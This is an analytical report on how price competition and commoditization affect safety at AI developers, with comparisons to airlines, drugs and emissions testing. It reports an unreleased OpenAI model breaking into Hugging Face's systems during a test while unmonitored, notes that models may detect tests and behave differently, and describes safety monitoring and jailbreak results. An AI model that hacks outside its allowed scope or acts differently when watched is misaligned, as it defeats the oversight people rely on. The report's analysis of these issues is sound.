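In all these cases customers wanted a safe product, even if they couldn't recognize one. But car owners who bring a polluting vehicle to an emissions test want the garage to pass it, and other people breathe the exhaust.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not compete by charging less. But an owner whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

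Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this meant the garage passed about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The estimate was slightly higher when Bennett and colleagues adjusted for mileage, model, age and neighborhood.

Several further comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had the largest effect on cars whose test results were easiest to manipulate. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely switched garages. When facing competition, new garages were more lenient than established ones.

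Competition explains only part of the fraud. Earlier studies in New York, California and Mexico, which examined an older kind of test, estimated that garages passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars they should have failed. Prices were fixed, so the New York study provides little evidence about the effect of low profits. It shows how garages behave when customers prefer less safety and can easily switch to another garage.

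Carmakers cheated on emissions too. Volkswagen installed devices that recognized laboratory tests and made its cars run more cleanly during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The research combined data on cars' actual emissions, which are more reliable than laboratory results, with information on emission standards, prices and competition. One of its two measures of competition was the number of similar car models a buyer could choose instead, which is close to what commoditization means for AI.

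### Inspection, liability and who gets hurt

| Industry | Can customers judge safety? | Who checks it? | Who is harmed? | Effect of lower profits or more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Mostly only after crashes | FAA inspectors, who can ground aircraft | Mainly customers | Somewhat more accidents at smaller airlines, while the industry became safer |
| Banks | Insured depositors have little reason to try | Bank supervisors | Insurance funds, taxpayers and other banks | Disputed |
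| Generic injectables | Hospitals and patients can't | FDA inspectors, with backlogs abroad | Patients | More recalls, and more shortages among cheap drugs |
| Emissions tests | Car owners want leniency | State auditors | People who breathe the air | More lenient passes, with prices fixed |

Airlines had the best outcome, probably in part because of inspection. Deregulation freed fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place. In 1978 the agency also made its rules for small commuter airlines much stricter, with new requirements for pilots, training and maintenance. Deaths per million passengers on these airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, while price competition was increasing. Rose's review concludes that the new rules appear to have had a dramatic effect, although reliable data on individual commuter airlines were scarce.

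Inspections work best when a company can't prepare for them. The FDA usually gave Indian drug factories weeks or months of notice, but it recently tried unannounced visits. According to Ball, the odds that the same factory would receive the worst grade were nearly 250 percent higher when the visit was unannounced. A factory with a 10 percent chance of the worst grade after an announced visit would have an almost 28 percent chance after an unannounced one.

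A regulator must also be willing to punish what it finds. Wosinska describes some drug manufacturers as "too important to fail". If one factory makes half of the country's supply of a cancer drug, closing it could harm more patients than its poor hygiene does, so the FDA is flexible. Manufacturers know this, which weakens the threat of punishment. New York had more freedom to punish garages, because drivers could go to a different one. In 2010 the state carried out almost 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109, yet the lenient passes continued.

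Airlines also pay for their accidents through insurance. In the five years after a crash caused by pilot error, an airline's additional liability premiums totaled about 90 percent of its previous annual premium. Together with other insurance increases, this cost about $10 million in 1990 dollars, a third to a half of the fall in the airline's market value. The rest may reflect customers' reactions, but these tend to fade quickly. After a DC-10 crashed in 1989, one in three travelers who would normally have flown on a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were almost back to normal.

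Liability is weaker for banks, generic drug makers and vehicle testing garages than for airlines. When a bank fails, its owners lose only their investment, and others cover the remaining losses. A patient may never learn that a weak or contaminated drug caused an illness, and nobody can trace a case of asthma to a particular garage that passed a polluting car.

### The conditions AI developers share

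AI developers most resemble drug manufacturers in how visible their quality is, although some outsiders publish safety ratings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, graded seven developers in summer 2025 and gave none of them more than a D for their plans to manage existential risks. Ishitani's results suggest that such grades will have little effect on sales unless they also predict problems for customers.

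Emissions testing is the better comparison for harm to people other than the customer. A customer with a prohibited request may look for the most permissive developer, much as some car owners look for a lenient garage. Most customers have no such request, so the pressure to loosen filters would come mainly from users whose requests are blocked by mistake. Commoditization makes it easier for these users to switch developers.

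AI developers are not inspected the way airlines are. The FAA can ground an aircraft, but the White House Accord's safety audits are voluntary. Surprise visits would also be less effective for AI, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even if its developer never intended it to cheat as Volkswagen did. Testers could instead examine records of ordinary use, if developers gave them access.

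Airline safety also improved because people could learn from frequent, limited failures. Investigators had several accidents per million departures to study, and most killed nobody. AI developers get similar feedback about everyday errors, which should help them keep improving the protections that customers notice. They can't use that feedback to learn how to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

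Charter value gives AI developers with good prospects, such as Anthropic, a reason to be cautious. A price war would weaken that reason, and developers with the weakest prospects would have the least reason to be careful. However, an argument similar to Boyd and De Nicoló's suggests that cheaper frontier models could make AI use safer overall, because more customers might turn to open-weight models without safeguards if the leaders kept prices high.

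The effect sizes in these studies do not carry over to AI. The airlines Rose studied typically earned or lost a few cents per dollar of revenue, whereas OpenAI's recent losses exceed its revenue. Rose suggested that the FAA could use the findings to decide where to send inspectors, since profits mattered most for safety at smaller airlines. That rule would not work well for AI, because one of the companies with the most capable models is also losing the most money.

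## Safety spending, testing and commitments at AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12 percent.

The figures cover a single week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on slowing down, so by its own account, how it divides its resources depends partly on its rivals.

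Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for Epoch AI. Research was only part of that spending, so if the July week was typical, the percentage implies that safety work used less than $600 million of computing power in the quarter, or about 3.5 percent of revenue. This excludes salaries and the filters that screen customers' requests.

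Cutting all of that work would therefore offset a price drop of only about 3.5 percent, far less than the price cuts of September 2026. A developer losing money in a price war could save much more by slowing its research on future models. Safety researchers might still lose chips to other teams when computing power is short, as it was at Anthropic that quarter.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI that is smarter than people. In 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, people familiar with it told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI was the clear market leader at the time, so a safety budget can lose out to other priorities even without a price war.

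A newer OpenAI figure, also 20 percent, measures the computing overhead of monitoring its models. Since August 2026, automated detectors have watched the company's most capable models whenever they use tools during training and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the monitored inference computing, which is the computing used to run models and produce output, not to adjust their parameters. If the monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's total computing, the overhead would be 5 percent of the total. A spokesperson said the overhead reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

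Comparisons that include the other developers mostly cover their practices. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but none of the indicators measures spending. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which develops Grok and is now part of SpaceX. At Alibaba, the team that builds the Qwen models shares safety work with the company's security team.

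Published safety plans have become more common. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. But companies now write some of these plans to address legal requirements. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published one to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union. The number of plans is therefore weak evidence of how much safety work companies would do voluntarily.

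### Time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI attributed the shorter testing time partly to automated tests. The Decoder noted that these reports came shortly before OpenAI revised its rules for releasing dangerous models.

In October 2024, Anthropic also extended the required interval between rounds of its main danger tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. In a review of its first year under the old rules, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The longer interval may well have improved the testing.

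By 2026 time was no longer the only limit on testing. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The company needed harder tests, so another month with the same ones would not have helped.

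Outside reviewers have little time between releases. Under its 2026 rules, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment on it within 30 days. It released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5, so a review could take up half the time that a model is the newest Opus.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four research organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors who are already on site while a model is in training could start earlier, which would partly offset a short gap between training and release.

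### Promises that depend on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, the company may relax a safeguard if a rival releases a dangerous model without a comparable one. The rival's model must have reached a level at which it could contribute to severe harm, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements only if it

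- judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has released open weights with no working filters, since almost any safeguard is stronger than none. The judgment about overall risk matters more, and imitation makes a permissive judgment easier to reach, because OpenAI's own version of a dangerous capability adds less risk once anyone can download a model that has it.

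OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without invoking this clause. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who make the final decision.

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

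Anthropic replaced the promise with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. The table summarizes them, along with the situation they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, while it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does |
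| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could afford too | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several developers are close together, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a commoditized frontier. Rapid imitation makes a clear lead rarer, so the first promise will seldom apply. The second promise is also less likely to apply when there are more competitors, because one careless developer is enough to cancel it. If each competitor independently had an 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all of them were careful would be 51 percent with three competitors and 17 percent with eight.

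Some of Anthropic's commitments still hold whatever its rivals do. It promises to maintain its existing protections against people with basic scientific training who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and its regular risk reports are new. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But rivals can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race, competitors slow down when a company credibly commits to going slower.

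The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and its reviewers complain of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting alternative. The other developers had committed to less. xAI has danger thresholds but no procedure that links crossing one to a decision about release, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework.

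### Restraint that cost money

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public and gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks that exploited such flaws without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

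Anthropic gave up sales of its best model, Mythos, although the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. If the company was already short of computing power that spring, as it was by the third quarter, it could serve customers of its other models with the chips Mythos would have used. It also had time to spare, with Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws by Epoch AI's June estimate. Anthropic had promised to do something close to this if it had a clear lead.

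In June, about two months after voluntarily holding back Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The US Commerce Department was stricter than Anthropic and ordered it to suspend Fable 5 within days, citing national security. The department later imposed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model.

OpenAI's most expensive known restraint followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the model because the company had underestimated it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

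Immediately afterward, OpenAI stopped research in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety research to the more secure computers first.

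Part of this effort repaired a gap that OpenAI should have closed earlier. OpenAI also delayed its next flagship model, Astra, only briefly. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed this and set out stronger safeguards, and the company began releasing the model within days, according to Fortune (2026). Still, the written rules influenced what OpenAI did. The framework required extra safeguards for a Critical model during development, before any release, and OpenAI added them.

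### Profits, racing or politics

| Date | Prices | Safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap models unsettle markets in January | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals in April |
| February 2026 | Months before the summer's cheap releases | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview |
| July–August 2026 | Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot release cheap models | OpenAI pauses some training and expands monitoring |
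| September 2026 | DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic lower prices | OpenAI releases Astra with extra safeguards |
| November 2026 | | OpenAI describes its pilot with outside assessors |

Falling profits don't explain this record well. Anthropic dropped its promise in a half-year when, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. Google and Meta weakened their pledges despite large profits from advertising. But OpenAI paused training and paid for new monitoring in a quarter when its losses exceeded its revenue. If the budget effect were driving these decisions, OpenAI should have been the company that cut back on safety.

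The weakened promises are more consistent with a race for capability. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. A company that loosens its rules has an incentive to blame its rivals rather than its own ambitions, but Anthropic told investors much the same thing in its prospectus, where a misleading statement could get it sued. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it develops self-improving AI, and it will not slow down alone.

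Politics also contributed. In explaining the February change, Anthropic cited a lack of effective regulation alongside "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. Washington's influence did not always favor speed, as the suspension of Fable 5 shows. Anthropic sometimes resisted that influence, and it lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

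Developers mostly showed restraint after a specific danger had appeared. Mythos could break into almost any common computer system, and OpenAI's model had broken into another company. Developers have their own reasons to prevent such break-ins, since the victims are identifiable and can sue. Neither episode is much evidence of how a company would handle a less visible risk while its prices were falling.

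Commoditization may have influenced these decisions through imitation, even if low prices did not. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's argument both concern a less careful rival with similar capabilities, and imitation makes such rivals more common. OpenAI wrote its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, a capable open-weight model. The timing suggests a link but could be a coincidence. The deepest price cuts came only in September 2026, so policies revised after that will be a better test, including OpenAI's replacement for the Preparedness Framework, which it announced in August.

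### When customers move to cheaper developers

The market-share effect depends on how much developers' safety practices differ and on how many customers switch. The table shows some of the Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026. "Current harms" includes performance on safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents, while "risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
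|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The three developers with the highest grades sell the most expensive models, and most of the others compete on price, release open weights or both. On the institute's scale, where an A is 4, the top three average 2.3 and the other six average 0.75. If a tenth of all AI use moved from the top three to the other six, the average grade weighted by use would fall by about 0.16, roughly half the gap between a C+ and a C.

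The safety gap between developers of cheap models and the top developers is widest on risk assessment, where customers are least likely to notice it. Z.ai and Alibaba get an F there, while the top three developers get a C+. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba are close to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta and xAI. Developers of cheap models seem to keep up better on the safety that affects their users than on the tests that protect everyone else.

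These grades partly measure openness, because reviewers can give little credit for work a company keeps secret. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before that summer's cheap releases. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI already had some of the worst grades for existential safety in the previous edition. Those grades came before the price war, so falling prices probably did not cause them.

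Direct tests of models support the same conclusion. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, used a common technique for getting around safeguards on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Bias is unlikely to explain so large a difference, although the US government regards DeepSeek as a strategic competitor. The companies and their models have changed since then, so the result may not apply to DeepSeek's current models.

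It is harder to establish how far customers have moved. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in January 2025. However, downloads measure curiosity more than lasting use. The same source describes three Chinese models from June and July 2026, made by Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, that came close to the American frontier at much lower prices. Moonshot is not among the nine companies the institute graded.

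The most detailed usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many models. In a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it reported that Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 percent of its weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. The average over the year was about 13 percent. OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare prices and switch between models, so these shares are probably much higher than in the overall market.

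Revenue has the opposite bias and understates the use of cheap models. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, far more than the publicly traded Chinese developers, but a cheap model handles more work for each dollar. If cheap models received 5 percent of customers' spending and cost a tenth as much per token as other models, they would process about a third of all tokens. Revenue also excludes downloaded models that run on users' own computers, because nobody pays the developer for them. OpenRouter's records exclude them too.

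The evidence therefore indicates that safety practices differ widely between developers and that some customers are moving to the less careful ones, but it is not enough to estimate the total effect. Price competition can also reverse this movement. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest safety grades, both made capable models cheaper in September, giving their customers less reason to leave.

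Market share matters less for catastrophic misuse than for accidents caused by AI agents inside ordinary companies. A person who wants to build a weapon needs only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards, even if almost nobody else uses it. Each additional user of an AI agent creates another opportunity for an accident.

### Safeguards that stay behind

A developer can't recall open weights, so weak safeguards on them are permanent. Anthropic's plan for protecting its most dangerous models had four layers: varying access by customer, filtering requests and answers in real time, examining conversations more closely afterward, and responding quickly when someone finds a way around the protections.

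All four of these layers run on computers that Anthropic controls. When a developer releases a model's weights, others can run the model on their own computers without these layers. The new operator may add its own filters but can also switch them off. The developer doesn't see the requests, so it can't detect misuse or close an account.

The only safeguard contained in a model's weights is its training to refuse harmful requests. That training is stored in the same numbers as the model's useful abilities, and anyone who has the weights can change them. A license may forbid this, but a developer can enforce it only against someone it can identify, and a person planning a serious crime has little reason to respect it.

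A developer's last chance to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is the decision to release its weights. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights can require new safety reports. The framework also calls for testers to measure what an attacker could get from the model after further training, rather than rely on its refusals. A developer that finds a serious danger this way can keep the weights closed or leave dangerous material out of the model's training data. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which all release open weights, each received an F for risk assessment, which covers this kind of testing.

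## Whether falling prices have slowed the race

By early December 2026, there was little sign that falling prices had made the race less worth winning. Spending rose during the price war, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models every couple of months, and the biggest developers all stayed in the race. But the deepest price cuts were less than three months old, and companies had made many of their spending decisions before the cuts.

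### Spending on chips and research

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build many of the data centers that AI developers use. Their capital spending passed $210 billion in the third quarter, 22 percent more than in the second and 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The table shows how much they planned to spend in all of 2026, in billions of dollars.

| | January | July | October |
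|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies' spending plans grew by about $80 billion in the first half of the year and then stopped growing. The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves about as much for the fourth quarter as they spent in the third. This leveling off could be an early effect of lower prices, but Microsoft blamed its $5 billion cut on outside suppliers who delivered capacity late.

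Industry-wide figures are an imperfect measure of the race, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Growth in chip sales also slowed too early for the price war to be the cause. The computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI estimates published in October 2026. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Nvidia's latest figures run only to July, before most of the price cuts.

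The developers' own financial accounts are more informative. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*). In the third quarter, during the price war, the figure rose to about 58 cents, partly because short-term capacity was expensive, so Anthropic's computing power grew less than its spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

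Part of this money pays for serving customers, which isn't part of the race. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving, according to press figures compiled by Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $6.5 billion on computing for everything except serving paying customers. The 2026 figure depends on how the company classifies its costs. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas 2026) cites an analyst who counts cloud partners' fees and free users' computing as costs of serving customers, which lowers Anthropic's gross margin from 85 to about 65 percent. Even on that basis, at least $3.2 billion would remain for research in six months, a faster rate than in 2025.

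### Releases, newcomers and one partial retreat

Nicolas puts the median time between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic at eight weeks. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two cheaper variants less than three weeks later. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5.

This comparison exaggerates the change, because the eight-week figure includes models other than new flagships. A price war could produce more frequent releases of cheap models even if research were no faster. Nolan notes that the September releases were not a major step up in capability.

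Developers announced delays in 2026 for reasons other than falling prices. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. To improve security, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model. Neither company said that lower prices had made a new model less worthwhile.

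The five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were all still releasing models in the second half of 2026. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, came closest to retreating. It uses low prices to sell its Grok models and rents some of its data centers to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's deals alone cover up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

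A developer that rents chips to a rival gives up some chance of overtaking it in return for a steady income. A follower might do this if winning the race had become less attractive, or simply less likely. Alderson, in *Winners and losers in the coming AI margin collapse (part 2)*, thinks xAI is unlikely to beat OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier but can win customers on price. However, SpaceX's decision to rent out chips does not slow the race as a whole, because the chips go to developers that are ahead of it.

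Low prices did not stop new developers from entering the market. Four joined Artificial Analysis' list of leading models in September, including MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Jefferies, as summarized by 李, attributes the growing number of competitors to distillation and regional support for local models. These newcomers make cheap models more plentiful, but they have not shown that they can advance the frontier. Low prices had not ended open releases either, since Moonshot was still preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3 during the summer.

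### Whether a lead is worth less

The price difference between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of what customers will pay for a lead. Nicolas compares average prices on OpenRouter:

| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Open-weight models, per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price as a multiple of open price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
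| Difference in price | $0.93 | $0.44 |
| Closed models' share of paid tokens | 68% | 30% |

Nicolas concludes from the higher multiple that the premium for the best models has grown, but the premium in dollars, which developers need to cover their costs, has fallen by half per million tokens. Closed developers also sell a much smaller share of the tokens. Traffic on OpenRouter would have had to grow almost fivefold since January for them to collect the same total premium.

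It may have done so, since traffic grew by 37 percent in October alone. The averages also cover different models in the two months, and OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price. According to Nicolas, OpenAI and Anthropic increased their combined share of AI spending among businesses in general from 67 to 86 percent in a year. The total reward for leading had therefore probably not shrunk much, although developers earned less per token.

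### Who keeps paying

Demand is part of the explanation. Before the price war, demand for tokens was already growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, its use on OpenRouter rose 172 percent in a week, Mills reported. A developer that expects such growth will buy more chips even if it earns less per token.

Investors have also been willing to pay in advance. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. In November, well into the price war, it offered the public about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Parekh reports that some investors had lowered the valuation they were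 discussing from $2 trillion to between $1.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion, still far above May's figure.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand. A company with reserves that large can choose how hard to race without much regard to current prices.

OpenAI depends more on outside money because its operating losses exceed its revenue. It raised $122 billion in March. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and in August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. A year of that revenue would cover less than two weeks of its third-quarter losses. Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, has a reason to tolerate the losses because payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

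Google and Meta rely on their parent companies' other businesses, and that support is becoming more expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent, kept its spending plan although its advertising revenue was growing at the slowest rate in five quarters, and its market value then fell by almost $500 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five biggest technology companies now spend more than their operations bring in. They increasingly borrow or issue shares to cover the difference. If lenders lost confidence, spending could fall quickly, regardless of how much the developers valued winning the race.

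Long computing contracts also keep spending high. They give a developer a reason to train its next model, because it has to pay for the chips anyway and can use spare ones for research at little extra cost. Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future computing and infrastructure, by Forlini's count, and some of the contracts last 20 years. Parekh and Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion, probably because they include more recent deals. A developer also can't recover what it paid to train a model, so it will keep selling that model at any price above the cost of serving it. This prolongs a price war but doesn't give the developer a reason to train another model.

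New contracts are better evidence of what developers currently believe. Around 30 September, eight days after the competing price cuts, Anthropic started signing leases for its own data centers, with rent totaling $125.2 billion over five years. A company that expected lower prices to make frontier models unprofitable would be unlikely to have signed them. The leases don't prove that Anthropic is racing harder, because it wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing power but also compete with it.

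### Scarce chips and competing countries

A shortage of chips could hide a prize effect. Suppose developers want 300 units of computing power but suppliers can deliver only 200. If a price war reduces the amount developers want to 250, they still buy 200, and their spending doesn't change. Alderson describes severe shortages of memory, chips, data centers and power. A better test would come if chips became plentiful while model prices were still falling, because any loss of interest in racing would then reduce orders.

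Better chips also lower prices without making a lead less valuable. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a developer's costs fall as fast as its prices, it keeps the same share of each sale as profit. OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed their September price cuts to greater efficiency. To the extent that they are right, those cuts are weak evidence of how developers respond to lower profits.

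Governments give developers a reason to race that doesn't depend on token prices. In March, months before the summer's cheap releases, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) described intensifying pressure between developers and between the United States and China. Hours after the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Government support can also keep a national developer in business when its sales would not.

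The spending record is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that commoditization had already made the race much less attractive to the leading developers. The prospect of a smaller reward for winning may have done little to discourage spending, or it may have had a larger effect that demand, scarce chips and political rivalry outweighed.

### AI that does AI research

Developers may also have a goal that token prices barely affect. A model that speeds up AI research is useful to its developer even if no customer pays for it. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

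Suppose an in-house model lets a developer do a year's research in six months. This gives the developer a lead only while rivals have no model as good, because rivals who could rent one would speed up too. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the model private and hard to imitate.

When prices fall, a developer loses less revenue by moving chips from serving customers to in-house research. If a chip's earnings from customers drop from $10 an hour to $6, moving it to research costs $4 an hour less in lost sales. A price war could therefore shift computing power toward research. The developer still needs money for chips, though, so the strategy depends on investors or on sales of other models.

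AI was already contributing to its own development before the price war. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest model had helped train itself and that Anthropic's Cowork, a tool for office work, had built itself. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best model at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for programming, longer tasks and generating data, and the company saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research.

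Model 2 is only modest evidence of a hidden lead. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release, and it improved on Mythos by less than Mythos improved on Opus 4.6.

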